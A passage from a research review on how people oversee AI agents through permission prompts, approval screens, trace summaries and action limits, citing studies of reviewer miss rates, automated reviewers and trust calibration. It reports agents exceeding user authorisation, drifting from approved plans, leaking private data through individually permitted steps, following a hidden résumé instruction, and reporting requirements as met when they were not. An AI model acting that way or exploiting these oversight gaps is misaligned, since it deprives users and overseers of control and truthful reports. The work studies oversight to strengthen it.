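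No proposal achieved all three. The aims conflict because a rule like "don't share anything embarrassing" is easy to write but hard to enforce exactly, while rules that software can check precisely are usually tedious to write. Six proposals let people write rules in ordinary language, and five used no rules from users, instead predicting from the context what the agent should be allowed to do. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which people would need if their approvals at midday contradicted their answers from the morning.

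The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 mostly offered a choice between constant questions and very little say:

- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that came under a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.
- In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, they could not set any permissions. The agent could open Gmail there without the approval that it needed elsewhere.
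- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users turn on an AI reviewer, but only for all the tools in a session at once.
- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept permissions that a user had granted in an old session if she reopened it, and the researchers found no way to withdraw them within the app.

These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date, but the differences show how little of a user's knowledge carries over. Two of the examples come from different modes of the same company's chatbot. A user who learned in one mode that it always asks before touching her mail would have been wrong to expect the same in the other. Standardising what "allow", "ask" and "never" mean would help her even if every product kept its own list of tools.

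### Letting software predict the answer

If people won't set permissions in advance and don't want repeated questions, an assistant might learn how each person decides and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with permissions to access personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They presented 205 people in the United States with tasks such as booking travel. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data the task didn't need.

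People's permission choices were hard to learn from. Nobody always shared exactly what the task needed, and only 19% did so at least nine times out of ten. They shared too much substantially more often than too little. They were careful with obviously sensitive items, refusing to share a child's name 65% of the time, but careless with items whose sensitivity was unclear. In 89% of cases, they shared the name of an online workspace, which is harmless, with tools that didn't need it.

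Participants had also said which data they thought each task required, so Wu and colleagues could separate misunderstanding from carelessness. People shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and nearly 38% of the time even when they correctly judged that it wasn't. A better understanding of what each task required would have prevented many of these mistakes, but not all.

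The researchers then built a system that predicts a person's choices from her past decisions and those of people who decide similarly. Its predictions matched her choices 85.1% of the time. With no record of her earlier decisions, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding her answers to one to four tasks raised it by 10.8 points. When the system made predictions only for the cases in which it was most confident, accuracy was 94.4%.

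The paper also reports that the system's precision was 92.8% and its recall 85.2%. If those figures refer to permissions that people granted, they imply that people said yes about 70% of the time. A program that always shared would then have scored about 70%, so the improvement to 85% is real but smaller than it first appears.

A larger problem is that accuracy here means agreement with the user, and users often overshare. A system that perfectly copied a user who overshares would do so every time, without the small chance that the user would notice. It is also unclear which of the user's choices the system should copy. Yan's participants approved 24 of the 56 actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. A system trained on the earlier answers would have blocked all 24, while one trained on the approvals would have allowed them, and both could fairly be described as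 following the user's preferences.

Wu and colleagues studied only access to data, and their participants made choices about imagined tasks. Choices about sending a message or buying a ticket may be harder to predict, because the right choice depends on the wording or the price as well as the type of action.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given non-experts agents with different numbers of actions and measured how well they oversaw them. Yan's materials could be used for this with only moderate changes. Half the participants could supervise an assistant with forty tools and the other half one with six. Within each half, some would see the tools under the four plain headings and others the tools' own names. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of fewer actions from the effect of better labels.

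Every group would have to judge the same good and bad actions, limited to those the six-tool assistant can perform. Before starting, participants would also need to read the full list of what their assistant could do and take a quiz to check whether they had understood it.

The study would have to be bigger than Yan's. With about 35 people in each of the two groups, Yan's main comparison had a margin of error of 12 points either way, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it would take about 140 people per group, or 560 in all. At the $10 Yan paid each participant, payments would total $5,600.

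## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment stopped most of the overreach, but they had nothing else to do, and bad requests were common. Someone who uses an agent all day sees mostly harmless requests, usually while thinking about something else. Permission prompts help her only if she still reads the ones for dangerous actions.

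### One dangerous command in a session

The largest test of this comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

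The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

People would have added very little as a second check on auto mode. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

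Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Part of the drop may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were clicking through them faster from the start.

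Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated reviewer, and it published the trial while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But none of their own files were at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. They were also professionals, so the trial doesn't directly measure how non-experts perform. This matters more since October 2026, when Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, because many users of those apps have never written code.

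In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

The published results don't include how many safe commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate the testers' d′. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for the automated reviewer, from earlier tests. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly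 concluded that the user had agreed to it. According to the post, auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

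People also miss problems outside coding, and when the agent doesn't ask for approval. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents they had secretly compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a résumé led an AI hiring assistant to favour a candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident about spotting the risks of AI.

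### Why people refuse plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely. They may well do so, but the rejection rates don't prove it. If one permission prompt in a thousand were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the prompts.

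A safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a different one. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. Users also tend to see plans at the start of a job, when they are still thinking about it, and those who ask for plans may be people who like to check things.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle requests for approval. How closely the practitioners checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the time pressure and what could go wrong. The researchers recommend that tools distinguish between refusing a single action and rejecting a whole approach, which is roughly the difference between the two kinds of prompt here. They also warn designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue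 rather than a settled preference.

Rising approval is just as hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But they also took longer, which would be unexpected if they had stopped reading. A growing backlog could explain the delay, and better code could explain some of the approvals.

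Showing the traveller a whole itinerary before the trip assistant books anything might still be worthwhile. She is more likely to have an opinion about four days in Lisbon than about the ninth request to open a web page. But she won't know from approving the plan whether the assistant will stick to it.

### Which commands people miss

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught 66.3% of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

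| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Erase everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the computer | Schedule a malicious program to run later | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contact an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Access beyond the task | Open a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The text of the script was in the log just above the prompt. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks meant to steal data.

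Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused to let the agent clear a folder of files that it could easily regenerate. Many players apparently judged commands by how alarming they looked.

Replacing a hundred odd-looking commands with six friendly names could give people less reason to be suspicious. "Send", like "analyze", is a familiar name that is the same every time, and the danger is in the details the agent fills in.

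The game is better for comparing types of command than for estimating how well people spot threats at work. About 34% of its commands were threats, whereas a real user may go weeks without seeing one. Players were there to look for threats, and nothing happened to their files if they missed one. They missed more towards the end of a playthrough, but they were also running out of time.

### Changing what the prompt shows

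Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an experiment on the wording of agents' prompts, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests. Six were malicious, including some where the harm depended on earlier steps. The d′ values below come from pooling each group's decisions.

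| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

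People refused more good requests as the screens became fuller, but the rise in d′ suggests that they also got better at telling good requests from bad ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, people did 7.9 points better with the last screen, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The fuller screens also took twice as long to judge. At 33 seconds each, the 18 requests in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes.

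Uninformative prompts also cause problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. It also found 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. They recommend warnings that interrupt users and let them verify the problem quickly.

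The share of bad requests that people stop varies enormously between these studies:

| Study | Bad requests among those shown | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | 66.3% |
| Yan, approving each action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% |

People may be better at catching bad requests when there are more of them. But in the three studies with higher rates, judging requests was the participants' only job, which could also explain the difference. None of the four studies varied only the share of bad requests, as Hossain and colleagues say future studies should. Yan's results count slightly against the idea that frequency helps, because the automated-review group saw mostly overreach and still did no better than the people asked to approve every action.

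### Attention as a limited budget

If each request uses up some of a person's attention, asking about more actions could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ requests:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%.

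Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with an AI model that scored 125 coding actions for risk and referred the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring every action let 57% through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. This attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that referred most routine actions, but never against one that referred about a quarter of them.

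No people took part, and Turan himself says these results follow from the assumption that people tire in this way. The model's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also generous, since the testers in Anthropic's trial caught about 17% early in their sessions.

That difference greatly affects how much it helps to cut prompts. Suppose the trip assistant shows its user 60 prompts during a long session, and one of them, at a random point, asks for approval of a dangerous action. A redesign removes 40 of the harmless prompts. Under Turan's formula with C = 25, the user approves the dangerous action in 21 of 100 such sessions before the change and in none afterwards.

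The answer based on the trial's figures is much less encouraging, assuming that detection falls in a straight line from 17% at the start to 5% at the fiftieth prompt and then stays there.

| Dangerous actions that get through, per 100 sessions | Turan's reviewer | Rates from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts | 21 | 90 |
| 20 prompts | 0 | 85 |
| 20 prompts, with half the dangerous actions made impossible | 0 | 43 |

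At the trial's rates, removing two thirds of the prompts would prevent only 5 of the 90 misses. Making half of the dangerous actions impossible would prevent another 42, because that doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The straight line is a guess, and non-experts reading plain descriptions might initially catch well over 17% of dangerous requests. Still, fatigue can't be the main problem if people miss most dangerous requests even before they tire.

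Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, budget the user's time instead. They noticed that people who find a mistake in an agent's work usually go back to the last point they trust, look for the first wrong step, correct it and wait for the agent to redo the rest. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

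T(i, j) = c + P × T*(j) + Σ Qₘ × (fₘ + rₘ + T*(m − 1)).

Here c is the time one check takes, and P is the chance that every step since i is right. Qₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m, fₘ is the time to find and correct it, and rₘ is the time the agent needs to redo its work. T* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best places to check.

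The researchers compared this schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 people from a university community. The extra checks cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time needed to deal with the agent's early mistakes by about 29%, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

The formula assumes that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, so it suits filling a shopping basket better than sending an email, which can't be undone if it goes to the wrong person. It also assumes that users who check a step will recognise whether it is right. In an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, eight participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. The researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

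Counting questions may also be too crude a way to limit demands on people's attention, since some questions take far more effort to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore tests how agents use interruptions when each task has a fixed limit, and compares the burden of their questions as well as the number.

### What a shorter list of actions could change

What these experiments imply for a smaller action space is inference, since none of them varied its size.

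A shorter list of actions doesn't guarantee fewer approval prompts, since the assistant could call "send" forty times in a day. Narrow actions may even need more calls to do the same job. Prompts become rarer only if the restriction makes some actions safe enough to run without asking, such as searching for flights with no access to the user's accounts. Fewer prompts would probably be worth having because they take up less of the user's attention, though based on the trial's figures they would prevent few misses.

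There is a better case that a small set of actions makes each prompt easier to judge. A company with six actions can design a good screen for each one. For "book", it could show the hotel, dates, price and cancellation terms, along with the limit the traveller set. Such screens are much harder to produce for an agent that writes its own commands. They are close to the fuller screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, but participants in that study made only 12 decisions each, so it doesn't show whether people would still read the details on their two-hundredth booking.

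By then, the uniform design might be part of the problem. Every "send" request would have the same layout and button, and usually the same right answer. Hossain and colleagues cite work on browser warnings and a field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when they resembled familiar boilerplate. No published study appears to have compared identical and varied formats for the same agent requests, and Yan's prompts all used one format. A uniform layout could also help, by teaching people where to find the one detail that changes. For most users that detail will almost never be wrong, and which effect is stronger may depend on how often it is.

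## Why can a short list of permitted actions still lead to an unwanted result?

Someone could judge every permission prompt sensibly and still end up with a result she had ruled out, because each prompt shows one action and the harm can come from several actions combined. Shortening the list of permitted actions does little to limit the possible combinations.

If an agent has k actions and takes n steps, there are kⁿ possible sequences. For the trip assistant's six actions and an errand of ten steps, this gives

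6¹⁰ = 60,466,176.

Six permitted actions can form about 60 million different ten-step sequences. A user who considered one per second would need almost two years to go through them all. Twelve actions would allow about 62 billion, so halving the list divides the number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but still leaves too many sequences for anyone to foresee.

If an agent has twelve permitted actions and a ten-step task, halving the number of steps reduces the possible sequences more than halving the number of actions. Twelve actions over five steps give 248,832 sequences, while six actions over ten steps give 243 times as many. A designer might therefore do better to have the agent stop halfway than to remove half its actions, provided the user really checks its work at that point.

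The formula leaves out the values that the agent fills in. If each action could take only ten different inputs, the ten-step errand would have about 600 quadrillion versions. But most sequences are pointless, and many differ only in the order of harmless steps. If order never mattered, the 60 million sequences would shrink to 3,003 combinations. Order often does matter, however, since an assistant that reads a bank statement before writing to the hotel could pass on more information than one that writes first.

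Counting only the harmful sequences would be more useful. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small model of an agent with 11 actions. Each action had to pass its own check, and the agent also had an overall limit on what it could disclose. A program searched for sequences that passed every check but still broke the limit. It found one three-step sequence and 29,337 seven-step sequences.

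Those 29,337 are only about 0.15% of all seven-step sequences, and many of them are probably the three-step failure with harmless steps mixed in. A user could never list them all, but she might understand the pattern behind them if someone pointed it out.

All these counts become meaningless if the list includes one general action. Suppose the trip assistant has five narrow actions and a sixth called "run code". In one step, a short program can read a folder of files, combine them, upload the result and delete the originals. The sixth action can therefore do most of what the other five do, along with many things the list leaves out, and limiting the number of steps no longer limits what the agent does.

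### A permitted email with forbidden contents

Hossain and colleagues describe a case that needs only three narrow actions. A user asks an agent to check her suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads the invoices but copies the raw records, instead of the totals, into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to email report.csv to the auditor.

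Nothing in this request looks wrong. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, a person has to connect the attachment with the earlier copying step and the user's original instruction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as an email to a stranger, is visible in the request itself.

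Removing actions would not help here, because the agent needs to read, write and send to do the job properly. A rule for a whole category, like those in Yan's experiment, would apply equally to the totals and the raw records. Narrowing an action could work. If "send file" became "send totals", and ordinary software calculated the totals from the invoices, the agent could not attach the records. However, the narrower action would be useful for very few errands.

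Permitted actions can also add up to a violation when each one discloses a little. Pandey and colleagues ran an agent built on a small open model, Qwen3-30B, through a calendar task 60 times. In 22 runs, it disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although every action passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that kept a running total of disclosures, no run exceeded the limit, and none of the harmless runs used for comparison were blocked. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the rate depends heavily on the model.

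### When a single run contains no evidence

Keeping a record of everything the agent has done solves the invoice problem in principle. But Pandey and colleagues also prove that some violations leave no evidence in such a record.

In one example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to propose a meeting time and allows it to share when she is free, but not why she is busy. The assistant reads her calendar, collects the free times and proposes one. It proposes slot 10 if her busy hour is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. She is free at the same times in both cases, so the proposal depends on why she is busy, which she wanted to keep private.

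The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, A and B:

if low(A) = low(B) and D(A) = D(B), then α(A) = α(B).

Here low is the user's request, D is the part of her calendar that the assistant may use (her free times), and α is the part of its answer that matters for privacy. When the request and the free times are the same, that part of the answer must be the same too.

A single run can never break this rule, because a run always matches itself. A checker that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including those in which the assistant leaks the secret. This is true of any checker, including a person approving proposals. She could refuse slot 11, but she would have no better reason to refuse it than an innocent proposal.

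The researchers also tried the example on nine AI models acting as judges. Eight never blocked a step in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked a step in 3 of its 30, about as often as it blocked harmless steps. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight of the nine spotted the problem every time.

The proof shows that such leaks are possible but does not show that they are common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in any of 80 scheduling runs. But the example used only three actions, so even a very short list offers no protection by itself. Restricting the assistant's information would protect the user. If it receives only her free and busy times, it cannot act on the reasons she is busy, so nobody has to watch for that kind of leak.

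### Checks that software can make in advance

Computer scientists studied the problem of combined permissions long before AI agents existed. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman examined systems in which commands can change who has access to what. They proved that no program can determine, for every such system, whether some sequence of commands would ever give a user a particular right, such as the right to read someone else's file. A program can determine this for certain restricted systems, such as those in which each command makes only one elementary change.

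This suggests a different argument for small, simple action sets, which doesn't rely on users' foresight. Engineers could search for harmful combinations of actions before releasing the agent, much as Rushby's program searched the autopilot. With 11 actions, Pandey and colleagues' program found the shortest harmful sequence in less than a tenth of a second. Such a search wouldn't work if "run code" were added, because no program can predict in general what an arbitrary piece of code will do.

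The search also needs someone to state the overall limit precisely. "Totals only" is easy to say but fairly hard to define for a computer, and the traveller planning a trip won't define it. Pandey and colleagues did not vary the number of actions either, so their timings don't show how much a shorter list would help.

### Showing people the consequence

If software can't rule out a harmful combination of actions, the person approving the last step needs to see how it connects to the earlier ones. Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on volunteers, the last of which was designed to show this connection. The third screen listed the agent's steps in chronological order, and the fourth arranged the same facts around the consequence.

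In the invoice case, the last screen showed the user's instruction in her own words, followed by the file's history beside the details of the email. A sentence just above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice records and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen did not label this a violation, so the volunteers had to decide for themselves whether it was one. They could check the sentence by opening the recorded events behind it.

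Volunteers who saw this screen approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who saw only a short description. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts, and it is unclear whether their arrangement helped. Volunteers who saw the screen also answered more questions about the situation correctly (81.7% against 57.1%), but they found the work more demanding.

The results for different kinds of violation are based on small numbers, but they show where people still struggled:

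| Unsafe requests approved | Log in order of time | Arranged around the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Tasks of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

Volunteers approved more than a quarter of the cumulative violations even when the screen stated the consequence. The new arrangement made no difference for violations that ran through a chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

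The sentence shown to the volunteers was also guaranteed to be correct. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequence, so the researchers tested a program that does this by tracking which files come from which. It detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative ones with its memory of earlier steps, but only 16 without it. Without the user's original instruction, it caught 30.

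The program's ability to block actions was more useful than the screen's warnings. When the program could block actions by itself, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of the 120 runs in which someone tried to mislead it, down from 52. The agent also finished slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104. But when the program misses a violation, the user may see a clear and reassuring screen about a harmful action. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to an incorrect consequence statement, and the researchers say this should be tested next.

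### Small mistakes in long records

The invoice agent did something its user had forbidden, but more ordinary failures involve no forbidden action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied these failures with Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses the web, works with files and can run code. Each of its three studies had 12 participants. All were employees of a large technology company who had used agents before, so non-experts would probably find overseeing the agent harder.

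In the first study, participants gave the agent errands and followed its trace, the record of its steps. One errand was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer.

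Every action in this errand was harmless, since the agent only read web pages and did arithmetic. A shorter list of permitted actions would not have prevented the mistake, and a prompt before each step would have given the user no reason to refuse. The mistake was an assumption that took up very little of a long record. Participants found that record wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

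The information needed to catch a mistake is often in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that 72% contained earlier evidence against the error. In 88% of those, no agent acted on that evidence.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation version was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

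| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart did worst on wrong answers. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." This is a problem for a standard vocabulary, because a row of familiar action names is essentially a flowchart. The sequence "search, read, calculate" fits a careful answer about the aquarium just as well as a careless one.

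The comparison is only suggestive, because the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each summary came with different tasks, some of which may have been easier. People also spent longest on the specification, partly because they kept going back to the full trace to understand it.

Diagrams can help in other settings. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Students with an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly, against 73.5% for those with plain text. However, nine in ten solutions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 90%. Better evidence is that the diagram helped students find the exact step with the mistake (85.2% against 66.1%). Each solution had only four to seven steps,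 and the diagram showed the numbers at every one, whereas a flowchart of web research doesn't show pages the agent never opened.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new design centred on the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace.

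With the new design, people made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77.1%), up from 35 (72.9%). The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271, but with so few people even this difference is uncertain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the answer with the new design (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

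The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly reported it as met. Standardised status labels on commercial agents would carry the same risk unless something other than the agent controlled when they appeared. The result is also a reason not to judge a display by how confident it makes people feel. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programming with agents, separately measures how careful people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with a planted defect.

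### Reviewing actions, sequences or outcomes

A person can oversee an agent by reviewing single actions, whole sequences or outcomes. The invoice case looks different each time:

| What the user reviews | What she sees | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The single action | An email to the auditor with report.csv attached | The file contains raw records |
| The sequence | Read invoices, write file, send email | The same three steps could have produced totals |
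| The outcome | The contents of the file, before it goes out | Other things the agent read or changed on the way |

A standard vocabulary works best for describing single actions. If "send" always means the same thing and always appears with the recipient and the attachment, a user can learn to read such a request quickly, which is enough to catch violations that are visible in a single action.

The action names show the order of the steps but not how one feeds into the next. Hossain and colleagues' program records three such connections: one file derives from another, someone copies a file somewhere, or someone gains access to a file. Labels like "made from" and "copied to" are about as plain as "send" and "delete", and products could standardise them too. It is unclear whether non-experts would follow a chain of these labels, given how little the consequence screen helped with long chains.

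Another weakness of advance approval is that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail the agent fills in later, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. The agent may also abandon the plan. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit, mostly in groups about coding or running AI models. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. The researchers suggest a dry run that previews the whole job, and a display that groups actions under the user's goals instead of listing them by time.

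A shared vocabulary of actions can name the kind of effect, such as money spent or a message sent, but the user has to supply the standard for judging the result, such as "totals only" or "use the real child price". The outcome also doesn't show what the agent did along the way. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of tasks. They often still completed the task successfully, in which case someone who checked only the finished work would have had no reason to object.

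Reviewing an outcome is most useful before it takes effect. Almost all the students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first, and some who wanted no interruptions during a file search still wanted to confirm the email. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and dry runs for this reason, along with plan previews and confirmation of risky steps. The trip assistant could show the traveller the finished message to the hotel, with any attachment open, and keep "send" as a separate action that runs only after the traveller has seen the message.

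## Do people trust a limited agent to the right degree?

A traveller who reads every draft before it goes out loses much of the time her assistant saved. Sooner or later she will accept some of its work without reading it. That can be the right decision, depending on how often the assistant is right and how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose that accepting work unchecked gains her b minutes if the work is right and costs her c minutes if it is wrong. If p is the chance that it is right, she comes out ahead on average when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

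p > c / (c + b).

If a correct booking saves two minutes of checking and a wrong one takes 30 minutes to sort out, the assistant has to be right more than 30/32 of the time, or about 94%, for skipping the check to save time on average. The game with the simulated adviser Marvin worked the same way, with a threshold of 80%.

Restricting an agent can lower the threshold for accepting its work unchecked by making its mistakes less harmful. If the assistant can hold a refundable room but can't pay for one, a mistake might waste five minutes, and the threshold drops to 5/7, or 71%. It would then make sense to accept the work of an assistant that is right 85% of the time without checking when it holds rooms, but not when it pays for them. The traveller can benefit from the restriction without getting any better at judging the assistant.

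### Trusting the whole and trusting the parts

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, review research on when people rely on machines. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since someone can trust a system and still not use it, for example because setting it up takes too long. They take the terms "misuse" (relying on automation where it isn't good enough) and "disuse" (rejecting automation that would have helped) from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty misused a faulty navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. An example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

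Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether a person trusts particular functions to different degrees or trusts the whole system equally. Suppose the trip assistant gets 99% of hotel bookings right but only 80% of ferry bookings, and nine in ten bookings are for hotels. Its overall success rate is 97%, above the 94% threshold. A traveller who knows only the overall rate will accept ferry bookings unchecked too, and lose an average of 4.4 minutes on each.

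A shorter list of actions could help a user learn how far to trust the assistant with each one. If the assistant takes 240 actions in a year, she will see each action about 40 times if the list has six actions, but only about 6 times if it has forty. With the shorter list, she therefore learns sooner how well the assistant performs each action. This advantage disappears if the designers shortened the list by merging actions, such as "book hotel" and "book ferry" into "book".

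Even 40 successes are fairly weak evidence. She would need to see 47 correct results in a row to be 95% confident that the assistant clears the 94% threshold. Most people will decide whether to trust it long before that, and an assistant that is right only 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of getting all of its first ten tasks right.

### When steady success stops people looking

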